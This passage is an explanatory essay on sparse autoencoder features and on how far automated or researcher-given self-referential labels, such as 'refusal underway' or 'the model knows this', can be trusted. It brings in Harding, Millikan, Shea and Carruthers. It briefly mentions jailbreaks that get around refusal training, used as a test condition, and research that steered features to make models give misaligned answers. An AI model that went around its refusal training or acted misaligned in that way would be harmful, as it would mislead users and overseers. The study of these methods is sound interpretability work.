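# How reliable are self-referential labels on sparse autoencoder features?

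## Sparse autoencoder features and how they are labelled

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those activations into parts that people can interpret. Each part is called a *feature*, and its value is zero on most words of a text and positive on a few. One SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, which have only index numbers after training. People, or more often other language models, then give each feature a short description, called its *label*. Most labels describe ordinary things such as cities, sarcasm or closing brackets.

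Some labels are self-referential, meaning they tie a feature to the model's own knowledge, actions, state or identity. For example, a feature that is active on the names of famous athletes might get the label "the model knows this". Another, active at the start of a polite refusal, might get "refusal underway", and a feature active on the word "I" in a chatbot's reply might get "self".

Each of these features might track something simpler than its label suggests. The athlete feature might track fame, which is a fact about the world. The refusal feature might track dangerous requests, or the chance that the next word is "sorry". The "self" feature might track first-person chatbot prose, whichever chatbot wrote it. The self-directed reading of such a label is that the feature tracks something about the model's own computation while it runs. The usual alternative is the world-directed reading,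 that the feature represents something in the text or the world, but the feature could also track only the words the model is about to produce. The label alone cannot show which of these is correct.

### The forward pass and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This computation is called a forward pass. To write a reply, the model runs a forward pass, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another.

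Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, also brings in information from earlier tokens. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts this sum into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

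Anything an earlier layer computes must therefore be in these vectors if later layers are to use it. Researchers mostly can't find this information by looking at single units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of those things occur at once.

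### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE looks for such combinations by passing the activations through a very wide layer in which almost everything must stay at zero. Write $x$ for the activation vector at one token. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern to compare with $x$, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that are on:

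$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix, is the direction of feature $i$ in the model's activation space. Training adjusts all these numbers over a large stock of activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues) so as to shrink the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second, the sparsity penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, so it usually favours copies made from few features. The directions have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some SAEs have no sparsity penalty and instead keep the $K$ strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, uses an SAE of this kind with 2,048 features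 and $K = 64$.

As a toy example, suppose the activation is $x = (3, 4)$ and three features have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their encoder rows are $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with encoder offsets 0, 0 and −0.1, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. The encoder computes −1 for feature 1, −2 for feature 2 and 4.9 for feature 3. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reconstructed activation is $4.9 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92)$, with a squared error of 0.01. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.49 and the total loss is 0.50. Features 1 and 2 together could have reconstructed $x$ exactly, at strengths 3 and 4, but the penalty would then have been 0.70. The loss is therefore lower with one feature and a small error than with two features and no error. Over many activations, this favours features that represent whole recurring patterns.

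The sparse autoencoder's training loss has no term for meaning or for how the model later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

### Steering and ablation

Since a feature has a direction, researchers can push along it. *Steering* adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction to the residual stream $h$ during a run:

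$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_i$$

In the toy case, steering with feature 3 at $\alpha = 2$ turns $(3, 4)$ into $(4.2, 5.6)$. Steering with feature 1, which was off, gives $(5, 4)$. The formula also works on a feature that was inactive in the run, so a dramatic effect from steering does not by itself show that the model was using the feature. There is also no common scale for $\alpha$. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used strengths of 2 to 4 to provoke bad behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,500 to 8,000 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They also had to discard settings that made too many answers incoherent.

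*Ablation* takes a feature out. The researcher sets its strength to zero and leaves everything else in place, which Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write as a subtraction from the residual stream:

$$h' = h - f_i\, d_i$$

Ablating feature 3 in the toy case leaves $(0.06, 0.08)$, which is the part the SAE failed to copy. Ablating feature 1 changes nothing.

Any sizeable change to the residual stream may disturb the output, so both interventions need a *matched control*, which is the same intervention with a random or unrelated direction of equal strength. Liu and Deng took features whose directions pointed clearly at particular output tokens and paired each with a feature of matched size, active at the same position, that pointed at nothing recognisable. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the first feature shifted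 its token's logit more than removing its partner did.

### Automated interpretation

Nobody can review the evidence for 131,072 features by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-4 received excerpts in which a neuron was active, with the activation value beside each token, and wrote a short explanation. A model then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. OpenAI's announcement covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly.

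*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a pipeline from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, that applies the same recipe to SAE features but uses less compute for scoring. The pipeline works as follows.

1. The researchers run the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
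2. For each feature they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. They put double angle brackets round the active tokens and list the strengths after the excerpt. In one of their sample excerpts the brackets enclose "over the moon", with strengths of 5, 6 and 9 on its three words.
3. A labeller model, Llama 3.1 70B, receives the marked excerpts with instructions to summarise the common pattern briefly and to pass over uninformative examples. The model answer for the sample is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."
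4. A scorer model receives the label and a mixture of excerpts, some of which activate the feature. In *detection* it picks out the excerpts that should activate the feature. In *fuzzing* it judges whether the brackets in each excerpt sit on the right tokens.

Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. The scoring step guards against labels that are too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it includes uses of "stop" where the feature is inactive, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

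Most people meet labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that lets users search more than 50 million features and other vectors. It keeps several labelling methods side by side, and a user can request a fresh label with a chosen method and labeller. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* is an adaptation of the method of Bills and colleagues. With Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, the labeller gets the top activating tokens and 24 tokens of text around each peak, and has to be concise. For scores the site offers, among others, Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, which is fuzzing on 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of strength, and 100 inactive ones:

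$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$TP/P$ is the share of active excerpts that the scorer judges correctly, and $TN/N$ is the share of inactive ones. If the scorer judges 90% of the active excerpts and 80% of the inactive ones correctly, the label scores 0.85. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

A self-referential label can earn about the same score as a label that only describes the text. If one labeller writes "tokens in which a chatbot speaks about itself" and another writes "the model's representation of itself", a scorer would mark the same words under either label, although only the second is a claim about the model. A high score shows that a label predicts which texts activate the feature, and both readings of the feature can explain that.

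The labeller and the scorer may also make the same mistakes, since both are language models looking at the same kind of evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that no true label exists to check against and that different labellers often contradict each other about the same feature. They propose using agreement between labellers as a substitute for a true label, but caution that agreement may reflect a shared bias. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that a label that is accurate for one feature may also fit many others, so accuracy does not guarantee that a label identifies a single feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites earlier advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about what a feature represents.

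### What the labeller never sees

The labeller sees only a few dozen snippets of text and the strength of one feature on them. It cannot see the model's other activations, so it cannot check, for example, whether the model could have answered a question about an athlete mentioned in a snippet. It usually also cannot tell who wrote a snippet. The snippets usually come from existing text collections, which the model reads rather than generates. If Llama processes a stored web page on which somebody declines an invitation, Llama itself is not refusing anything, so a labeller that writes "refusal underway" has added "underway" without evidence from the text.

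Labellers also mostly don't see weak activations, because labels are usually based on a feature's top-activating examples, the texts on which it is strongest. These examples can be unrepresentative. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples led their labeller to write about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When they drew examples from the whole range of strengths, the label expanded to include "buff", "buffs" and the television heroine Buffy. The feature seems to be tied largely to a string of letters. The same could happen with "self". Sampling widely also has a drawback. For a feature about food and leftovers, the mixed examples confused the labeller, which gave a vague description of prepositions and articles.

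Excerpts show when a feature is active, but not what it does to later layers. Bricken and colleagues require a description of each, and require the two to be consistent, before they count a feature as understood. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and the excerpts would look the same in both cases. Liu and Deng trace this gap to the SAE itself. A feature's encoder weights determine which activations switch it on, its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream, and the two can differ. A label written from excerpts therefore describes what the encoder responds to, while steering tests the effect of what the decoder adds. A feature can also change where the next layer's attention goes without favouring any recognisable word, in which case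 neither the excerpts nor a list of promoted tokens would show what it does.

Some newer methods give the labeller partial information about a feature's effects. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* adds the ten tokens whose logits the feature's direction raises most. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), which announced the method, describes a feature that the older method had labelled "citation numbers". In every excerpt, the token right after the feature's peak activation was "8", and the new label is "say 8". The label changed from describing what the model has read to describing what it is about to write. A feature labelled "refusal underway" could likewise be a "say sorry" feature. The list of logits is only a proxy for the feature's effects, because it comes from multiplying the direction by the unembedding and skips every layer in between. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo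 and colleagues, 2026) uses no excerpts. It inserts a feature's direction into a language model and fine-tunes the model's later layers to describe it in words.

### Names that come from the researcher

Automated interpretation starts with a feature and generates a label for it. For many of the best-known self-referential features, a researcher instead started with a concept, looked for a feature that matched it, and named the feature after the concept. We can call this second method *researcher gloss*.

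The researcher begins with two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, that differ in the property of interest, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The next step is to compute, for every feature, the difference between its average strength on the two sets,

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i(A) - \bar{f}_i(B),$$

and to rank the features by it. The feature at the top separates the sets best, and "the refusal feature" is then the natural thing to call it. Researchers found "known entity" features in a similar way, by contrasting well-known names with obscure ones.

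A feature can separate the two sets by chance. Suppose each set held eight prompts and each of 131,072 features had an independent 50% chance of being on for each prompt. The chance that a given feature is on for all of $A$ and off for all of $B$ would be 1 in 65,536, so about two features would separate the sets perfectly. Real features don't turn on at random like this, and testing on fresh prompts weeds out most flukes. The more serious problem is that the two sets differ in several ways at once. Refused requests tend to mention weapons or drugs, have a certain tone, and be followed by different words. Fresh prompts don't help here because they differ in the same ways. The label "refusal underway" picks out one of these differences, and the ranking gives no reason to prefer it.

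*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, for example, trained an SAE on activations from 500 runs of a robot-control model and looked for features associated with success or failure. The word "know" in the title is less guarded than the paper's description of its method, which refers to "outcome-associated information". A feature that is stronger in failed runs might represent the model's prospects, or it might represent a cup lying on its side in the camera image.

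In practice, researchers mix the two routes. Vetter and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on harmful advice and another on good advice from the same field, then ran both on 44 prompts. They ranked the features by the difference in average strength between the two copies, rather than between two sets of prompts, and read the labels of the top 200 in each direction. Most of these features had no evident link to alignment, and the researchers kept about 30 per model whose labels fitted their hypothesis. Some of the features that harmful fine-tuning had weakened had labels about refusal and assistant identity.

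As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same top-200 pools. At the best coherent setting, these features produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20 per cent of the time on average, against 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the features chosen by label. So the labels helped find features with the expected kind of effect, although only about a fifth of the chosen ones worked. The experiment tested whether features could make a model misbehave, so it could not show whether a feature with a label about assistant identity has anything to do with the model's identity.

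### One feature, two labels

Feature 56279 comes from an SAE on the residual stream at layer 15 of 32 in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It has two labels on Neuronpedia. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using the concise *np_max-act* method, generated "Formal documents and articles". OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using the method adapted from Bills and colleagues, generated a label saying that the feature detects "self-referential assistant utterances", tokens in which the model refers to itself with phrases like "as an AI".

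The other data on the page do not favour either label. The feature is active on 0.194 per cent of tokens, about one in 500, which is compatible with both. The tokens its direction promotes most include "FD", "elsea" and "Collision", all with tiny weights, so its direct effect on the output is also uninformative.

One labeller may be wrong. Or the feature may respond to a stiff, impersonal register that official documents share with chatbot disclaimers, and each labeller described the half that stood out in its excerpts. Or the feature may mix two unrelated patterns. Checking the texts at all activation strengths, and trying new ones such as a press release with no "I" in it or a disclaimer from a different company's chatbot, would help narrow down the explanation.

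Even if GPT-5-mini's label is right, it describes a kind of utterance, which is a property of text. The same property would appear in a transcript of somebody else's chatbot, and a feature that is active there is a detector of assistant talk. Neither labeller had the means to determine whether the feature has any connection with Llama's own workings, but a hurried reader who sees "the model speaks about itself" on a feature's page will probably assume that it does. Such labels are used in research. The account that requested the second label has the same handle as the code repository of Vetter and colleagues, who searched layer 15 of this model, among others, and used GPT-5-mini to write labels where Neuronpedia had none.

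Labels often clash like this, but not always. Two labellers using different methods both described a feature in the base version of Llama, which has no chat training, as text that explains the purpose of a document. The labels for another feature from the chat model partly agree. One labeller gave "questions and answers", and the other gave a long phrase about requests for solutions, citations and Q&A-style text.

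### "Self" without an assistant

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained to continue web text. It has no chat training or assistant role, and it doesn't usually call itself an AI. It nevertheless has a feature labelled "references to the concept of self, including self-identity and self-perception". GPT-4o-mini wrote that label, and the older GPT-3.5 had written a similar one about pronouns and self-identity.

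The SAE behind this feature takes in the residual stream after only one of the model's twelve layers, when little processing has happened. The feature most strongly promotes the tokens "selves" and "self" as they appear inside longer words, followed by fragments such as "tremend" and "conduc". This evidence fits a feature for the word "self" and its relatives much better than a representation of GPT-2 by GPT-2. The label is loosely true, since texts full of "self" and "themselves" do refer to selves, but to people's selves rather than GPT-2's.

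The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has a feature labelled "questions and reflections about identity and self-awareness". "Identity" is among the tokens it promotes, and "themselves", "oneself" and "itself" are among those it suppresses. Web text contains plenty of people asking who they are, and a feature that marks the topic would help a model predict such text.

The shortest labels are the easiest to misread. Neuronpedia's recent *np_max-act* output includes a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B that GPT-5 labelled "self". The excerpt beside it is about addiction treatment, and the relevant word is "self-monitoring".

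## What makes a feature about the model's own computation

A feature can be closely tied to a model's behavior without representing that behavior. The feature labelled "refusal underway" might represent a topic in the text or a property of the world. It might also be a command, which causes later layers to produce a refusal, or a monitor, which registers that the model is set to refuse. Most people who see the label will probably assume the feature is a monitor. The labels in the other two running examples can be read in the same ways.

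| Label | Topic in the text | Property of the world | Command | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the model knows this" | Prose that treats a name as familiar | The person is famous | Give an answer | The model has the facts to answer |
| "refusal underway" | Declining, or a dangerous subject | The request is harmful | Refuse | The model has settled on refusing |
| "self" | First-person chatbot prose | What chatbots in general are like | Write "I" or "as an AI" | Something about this very system |

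Philosophers have given commands and monitors too little attention. Ward (2026) points out that the literature on representation has relied mostly on examples like fly detectors and edge detectors, which describe the environment, although neuroscientists also regularly ascribe content to motor commands, error signals and internal tracking states.

### Three criteria for representation

In machine learning, people often call any intermediate activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word more strictly, for a state that helps explain how a system performs a task. In one of her invented examples, GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and takes the patient to be the unwell one. With "he" in place of "she", it picks the doctor. A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male.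 Harding proposes three criteria for testing explanations like this:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to represent the property wrongly.

For information, Harding asks whether a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and have it succeed on inputs it has not seen. A successful probe guarantees a certain amount of mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activations $h$:

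$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before we know the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. If a model refuses half of a set of requests, the uncertainty about refusal is 1 bit. A feature that is active exactly when the model refuses removes all of that uncertainty.

A researcher can test whether the model uses the information by reducing it and checking whether the model gets worse at the task. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires the intervention to increase the uncertainty of every probe that could plausibly stand in for them. For example, if a probe's probability of refusal falls from 95% to 50%, its uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. The intervention should leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is difficult because the same numbers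 carry information about many properties. Ablating one SAE feature is a narrower test than Harding's. If the model still refuses, it may be getting the same information from other features.

An activation misrepresents a property when later layers use the activation in the usual way and process the input as if it had a property it lacks. Harding imagines a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misidentifies "waltzes" as a verb.

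These criteria come from the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding's main illustration is Nicholas Shea's theory, in which a component represents a property if it carries correlational information about that property and this information helps explain how the system performs a function that learning or selection has stabilised. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) also explains error through function. The function of a type of thing is roughly whatever it has done that explains why it keeps being reproduced, and a particular instance can fail to do it. For example, the eyeblink reflex exists because it keeps foreign matter out of the eye, even if most blinks keep nothing out.

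In a language model, training takes the place of natural selection. Harding notes that this complicates matters because current models are trained in several stages with different objectives. A refusal feature might at first have helped the model predict web text in which people turn down invitations, and chat training might then have given it control of the model's own refusals. Its function, and so perhaps what it represents, could have changed.

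*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the misrepresentation criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the marks of a belief, and calls the misrepresentation criterion redundant for identifying beliefs. For self-referential labels, though, it may be the most useful of the three criteria, because rival interpretations of a feature often predict the same activations but differ on which of them are mistakes. For example, suppose the feature labelled "the model knows this" is on for a celebrity about whom the model has no facts. The activation is correct if the feature represents fame, but an error if it represents the model's knowledge.

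*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general and so less explanatory. The objection is somewhat persuasive here, since a label like "the model knows this" mentions no task. But a researcher who tests the feature only on trivia questions has evidence only about trivia questions, even if the label is broader.

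### Why covariation is too weak

Harding writes about properties of inputs, whereas "refusal underway" refers to a property of the model's processing. Extending only the information criterion to processing, so that a label is true if the feature varies with the processing, would make nearly every label self-referential. A feature at layer 15 depends entirely on what layers 1 to 14 have computed. If it is active on mentions of Paris, it varies with what those layers computed from words like "the French capital", but it is still a feature about Paris.

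The Paris feature also passes the use criterion, because the model uses it to answer questions. The pattern of errors shows whether the feature means "this text concerns Paris" or "the model is processing something about Paris." Suppose a researcher switches the feature on while the model reads about Rome, and the model then recommends the Eiffel Tower. The feature gave the later layers false information about the text. If the feature were about the model's own processing, its activation would have been correct, since the model really was processing something about Paris, and the wrong answer would be hard to explain.

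Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine what different kinds of evidence about refusal can support. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the model represents refusal there. Earlier layers might encode another concept, such as danger, that influences both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this supports a causal claim under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues rank automated labels below both kinds of evidence and cite work in which labels scored well even on random structure.

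### Holding the text fixed

A better test varies the text and the internal state separately. Write a feature's value as $f(t, s)$, where $t$ is the text and $s$ is the internal state that the label mentions. There are two comparisons to make:

$$\Delta_{\text{state}} = f(t, s_1) - f(t, s_0) \qquad \Delta_{\text{text}} = f(t_1, s) - f(t_0, s)$$

A feature should have a large $\Delta_{\text{state}}$ and a small $\Delta_{\text{text}}$ if it tracks the state, and the reverse if it tracks a topic.

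The first comparison is impossible in an unmodified model, because the model's activations at a given token depend only on its weights and the text so far. The model may pick the next token at random, but that token then becomes part of the text. So the same text always produces the same state, and "being a text that this model refuses" is a property of texts. To make the comparison, a researcher has to change something besides the text. They could compare two copies of the model with different fine-tuning, or intervene on the activations during a run. In *concept injection*, for example, researchers add a concept's direction to the activations and ask the model whether it notices anything.

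Suppose a researcher compares two copies of a chat model, the original and one fine-tuned to decline everything. Both copies get two prompts, one asking for a French translation of "I'm afraid I must decline" and the other asking how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The original answers both, and the fine-tuned copy refuses both. The researcher reads three features at the last token of each prompt, before the reply starts, because once the refusing copy has written "Sorry", the two copies are no longer processing the same text.

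| Prompt | Model | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About declining | Refuses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| About declining | Answers | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| About knives | Refuses | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| About knives | Answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A tracks the text. Swapping the prompt changes it by 6, and swapping the model has no effect. Feature B tracks the model's state, and these effects are reversed. Feature C is on only when the text is about declining and the model is refusing, so changing either condition affects it only when the other is met.

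If the researcher had compared only the first row with the last, all three features would have scored 6 against 0. The usual comparison of refused and answered requests can confuse subject with refusal in the same way. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which no method can separate using data in which the two always change together.

Within a single model, researchers can partly distinguish features that represent refusal from features that represent danger in the request. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal training) can make them answer dangerous ones. If a feature is active when the model refuses harmless requests and inactive when it answers jailbroken ones, the feature probably doesn't represent danger. But this test can't rule out every property of the text, because something in the text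 always leads the model to refuse.

Even for Feature B, the label "refusal underway" needs more evidence. The feature may only represent saying sorry, which the researcher could check by getting the model to refuse with a bare "No" and to write "sorry" in a letter of condolence. Feature B might also represent danger, if fine-tuning made the refusing copy treat every request as dangerous, including those about translations and kitchen knives. The feature would then change while the text stayed fixed, but only because the model had misread the text. Holding the text fixed therefore shows that a feature depends on the model's internal state, but it doesn't rule out that the feature represents a mistaken reading of the text.

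### Signals that both describe and direct

One signal may be both a command and a monitor, though the table of readings treats these as alternatives. Millikan starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can serve as instructions for what to buy or as a record of what somebody has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag in the first case and in the list in the second. Millikan calls the first use *directive* and the second *descriptive*. She argues that some representations have both roles at once and names them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

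One example is a hen's food call. It directs the chicks to come and eat, and it works properly only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also describes where the food is. The chicks presumably respond directly, without inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Millikan therefore considers such signals more primitive than pure descriptions or pure commands, which an animal can use only if it can combine them by inference.

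A refusal feature could easily work like the hen's call, describing the request as harmful and directing the model to refuse, with no separate step in between. The label "refusal underway" would then be wrong about the descriptive half, which concerns the request. The feature would be about the model only in the sense that it directs the model's behavior.

Millikan's account of human intentions makes the label more plausible. A person's intention to leave at six directs that departure and also describes it as something that will happen, so the person can plan around it. Millikan argues that if the brain already represents what it is definitely going to do, building a second representation for planning would be wasteful. The same might be true of a language model. Once part of the model has settled that the reply will be a refusal, other parts could use this information, for instance to avoid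 starting a numbered list of steps or to prepare an offer of safer help. "Refusal underway" would be a fair label for a feature that both directs the refusal and represents it as coming.

So it matters what else the model uses the feature for. If ablating the feature stops the refusal, the feature works at least partly as a command. If the feature were purely a monitor, the model would still refuse after ablation, but it would do worse at anything that relies on registering the refusal, such as correctly answering "are you going to help?" For an intention-like feature, a researcher would want to see both roles, but they are awkward to test together because stopping the refusal also changes what there is to describe. The researcher could force the refusal, for example by supplying its text, and then see whether ablation still affects the planning.

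In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if theories like Millikan's, which derive content from function, count simple representations as pushmi-pullyu, they end up counting every representation as pushmi-pullyu. If Artiga is right, we learn little by calling the refusal feature pushmi-pullyu. We would still learn something by finding out whether its descriptive content is about the request or the model.

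### Using knowledge without representing it

The feature label "the model knows this" raises a question that psychologists have debated about monkeys, which is whether they are aware of what they know. In a typical experiment, a macaque makes a judgement such as which of two lines is longer. It gets a reward for a correct choice and a short time-out for a wrong one, but it can also skip the trial. Most macaques skip more often as the judgement gets harder, and some researchers take this as evidence that macaques are aware of their own uncertainty.

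Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think that an estimate of risk is enough to explain why a monkey skips a question. On their account, the monkey imagines pressing either answer button, expects a time-out, and prefers the skip button. Its uncertainty affects its choice, but it doesn't have to represent that uncertainty. They cite experiments in which capuchin monkeys made poor use of the skip option when there were two possible answers and a guess succeeded half the time. The capuchins began to use it well when there were six answers and guesses succeeded less than 20% of the time. This is what we would expect if capuchins are simply less bothered by risk, as Carruthers had suggested beforehand.

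In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers separates two senses of "metacognition", one for processes that monitor or control other processes and one for processes that represent them. The second sense involves metarepresentation, which means representing a representation as a representation. His example is an animal deciding whether to take a memory test. It could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever image comes to mind. If it has forgotten, no image comes to mind and it skips the test. The animal's behaviour then depends on whether it remembers, even though the rule is about what was on the screen.

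A language model could follow a similar rule, giving a birthplace if it retrieves one and otherwise writing "I don't know". A feature in this process would correlate with the model's knowledge and help determine whether the model answers, but the feature wouldn't have to represent that the model knows anything.

There is some evidence that the two can occur separately in people. Carruthers and Williams report a study by Nicholson and colleagues in which adults did a skipping task like the macaques' and another task in which they stated how confident they were. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as the comparison group at skipping but worse at judging their confidence. Carruthers and Williams accept that this isn't conclusive, because people might have two separate kinds of metacognition.

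Proust (2019) objects to defining metacognition as second-order, because that lets a definition settle what should be a scientific question. As she uses the terms, metarepresenting requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, and metacognition may not. Langland-Hassan observes in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that whether the skipping experiments test metacognition at all depends on what one thinks metacognition requires.

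Shea takes a position in between, which may suit SAE features better because nobody expects a single feature to be a full-blown thought. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, he holds that a signal can be a metarepresentation without involving any concepts of the mind. Its correctness condition (what must be true for it to be correct) only has to concern a contentful property of a mental representation or process. For instance, the feeling that a step in reasoning is shaky makes a person more likely to stop and check. Shea argues that this feeling represents how reliable the step is because it roughly correlates with reliability and is useful because of that correlation.

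Shea had earlier argued that even a simple learning signal can meet this standard, in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014). The signal, which dopamine neurons in the midbrain broadcast, is the difference between the reward an animal gets, $r$, and the reward it expected, $V$. The animal uses it to correct the expectation:

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,\delta$$

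If the animal expected 4 drops of juice and got 6, then $\delta$ is 2, and with a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 the new expectation is 5. For Shea, the signal describes the old expectation as 2 too low and directs the system to raise it, so it is a pushmi-pullyu representation about the content of another representation. He adds that being about another representation isn't enough, because the correctness condition has to involve what that other representation represents.

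By this standard, a feature that tracked the overall length of the residual stream vector would not be a metarepresentation, even though it would be accurate to label it as concerning the model's internals. A feature that tracked whether the model had retrieved the correct birthplace would be a much better candidate. On Carruthers's alternative account, that feature would only estimate how likely an answer is to succeed.

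### Two models reading the same question

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two copies of a model on documents about Mirela Dobrin, an invented person. The first copy's documents describe her as an obscure village clerk and give her birthplace. The second copy's documents call her a world-famous singer but contain no facts about her life. The researcher then asks both copies "Where was Mirela Dobrin born?" and uses the same SAE on each to look at the feature labelled "the model knows this".

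If the feature depends only on the wording of the question, it should have about the same value in both copies. It should be stronger in the first copy if it represents what the model knows, and stronger in the second if it represents fame. The contrasts used to find "known entity" features can't separate fame from knowledge as well, because a model usually knows more about famous people.

Suppose the feature's value is 5 in the first copy and 1 in the second, and the researcher finds the same pattern for hundreds of other invented people. The feature then meets Harding's information criterion for knowledge. To test for use, the researcher ablates the feature in the first copy. If that copy now declines to answer but still completes "Mirela Dobrin was born in" correctly, the model was relying on the feature to decide whether to answer, not to store the fact.

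To test for misrepresentation, the researcher steers the second copy with the feature. If the copy confidently gives a false birthplace, Millikan's theory offers an explanation of what went wrong. On her account, a description is true when the conditions hold that its user needs in order to succeed as designed. The components that respond to this feature by giving an answer can succeed, other than by luck, only if the model has stored Dobrin's birthplace. So the false signal is about the model's own store of facts, not about Dobrin, whose fame doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

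That would be good evidence for the self-directed reading, but the feature could still be tracking a cue. Suppose a third copy had seen Dobrin's name thousands of times in guest lists, with no other information. If the feature is strong there too, and the copy makes up a birthplace, the result can be described in two ways. The feature may represent knowledge but often activate wrongly on familiar names, or it may represent familiarity, which the model relies on too much. Familiarity is also a fact about the model, or at least about its training, so neither description makes the feature purely world-directed. But "the model has seen this name a lot" claims less than "the model knows this". I don't think the criteria decide between the two descriptions without some view about which effect training was reinforcing.

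### What "self" adds

A system can represent something that is itself without representing it *as* itself. In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him about the mess. Eventually he realised that the bag was his own. He had been thinking about himself as "the shopper with the torn bag", but he stopped and looked in his trolley only when he thought "I am making a mess".

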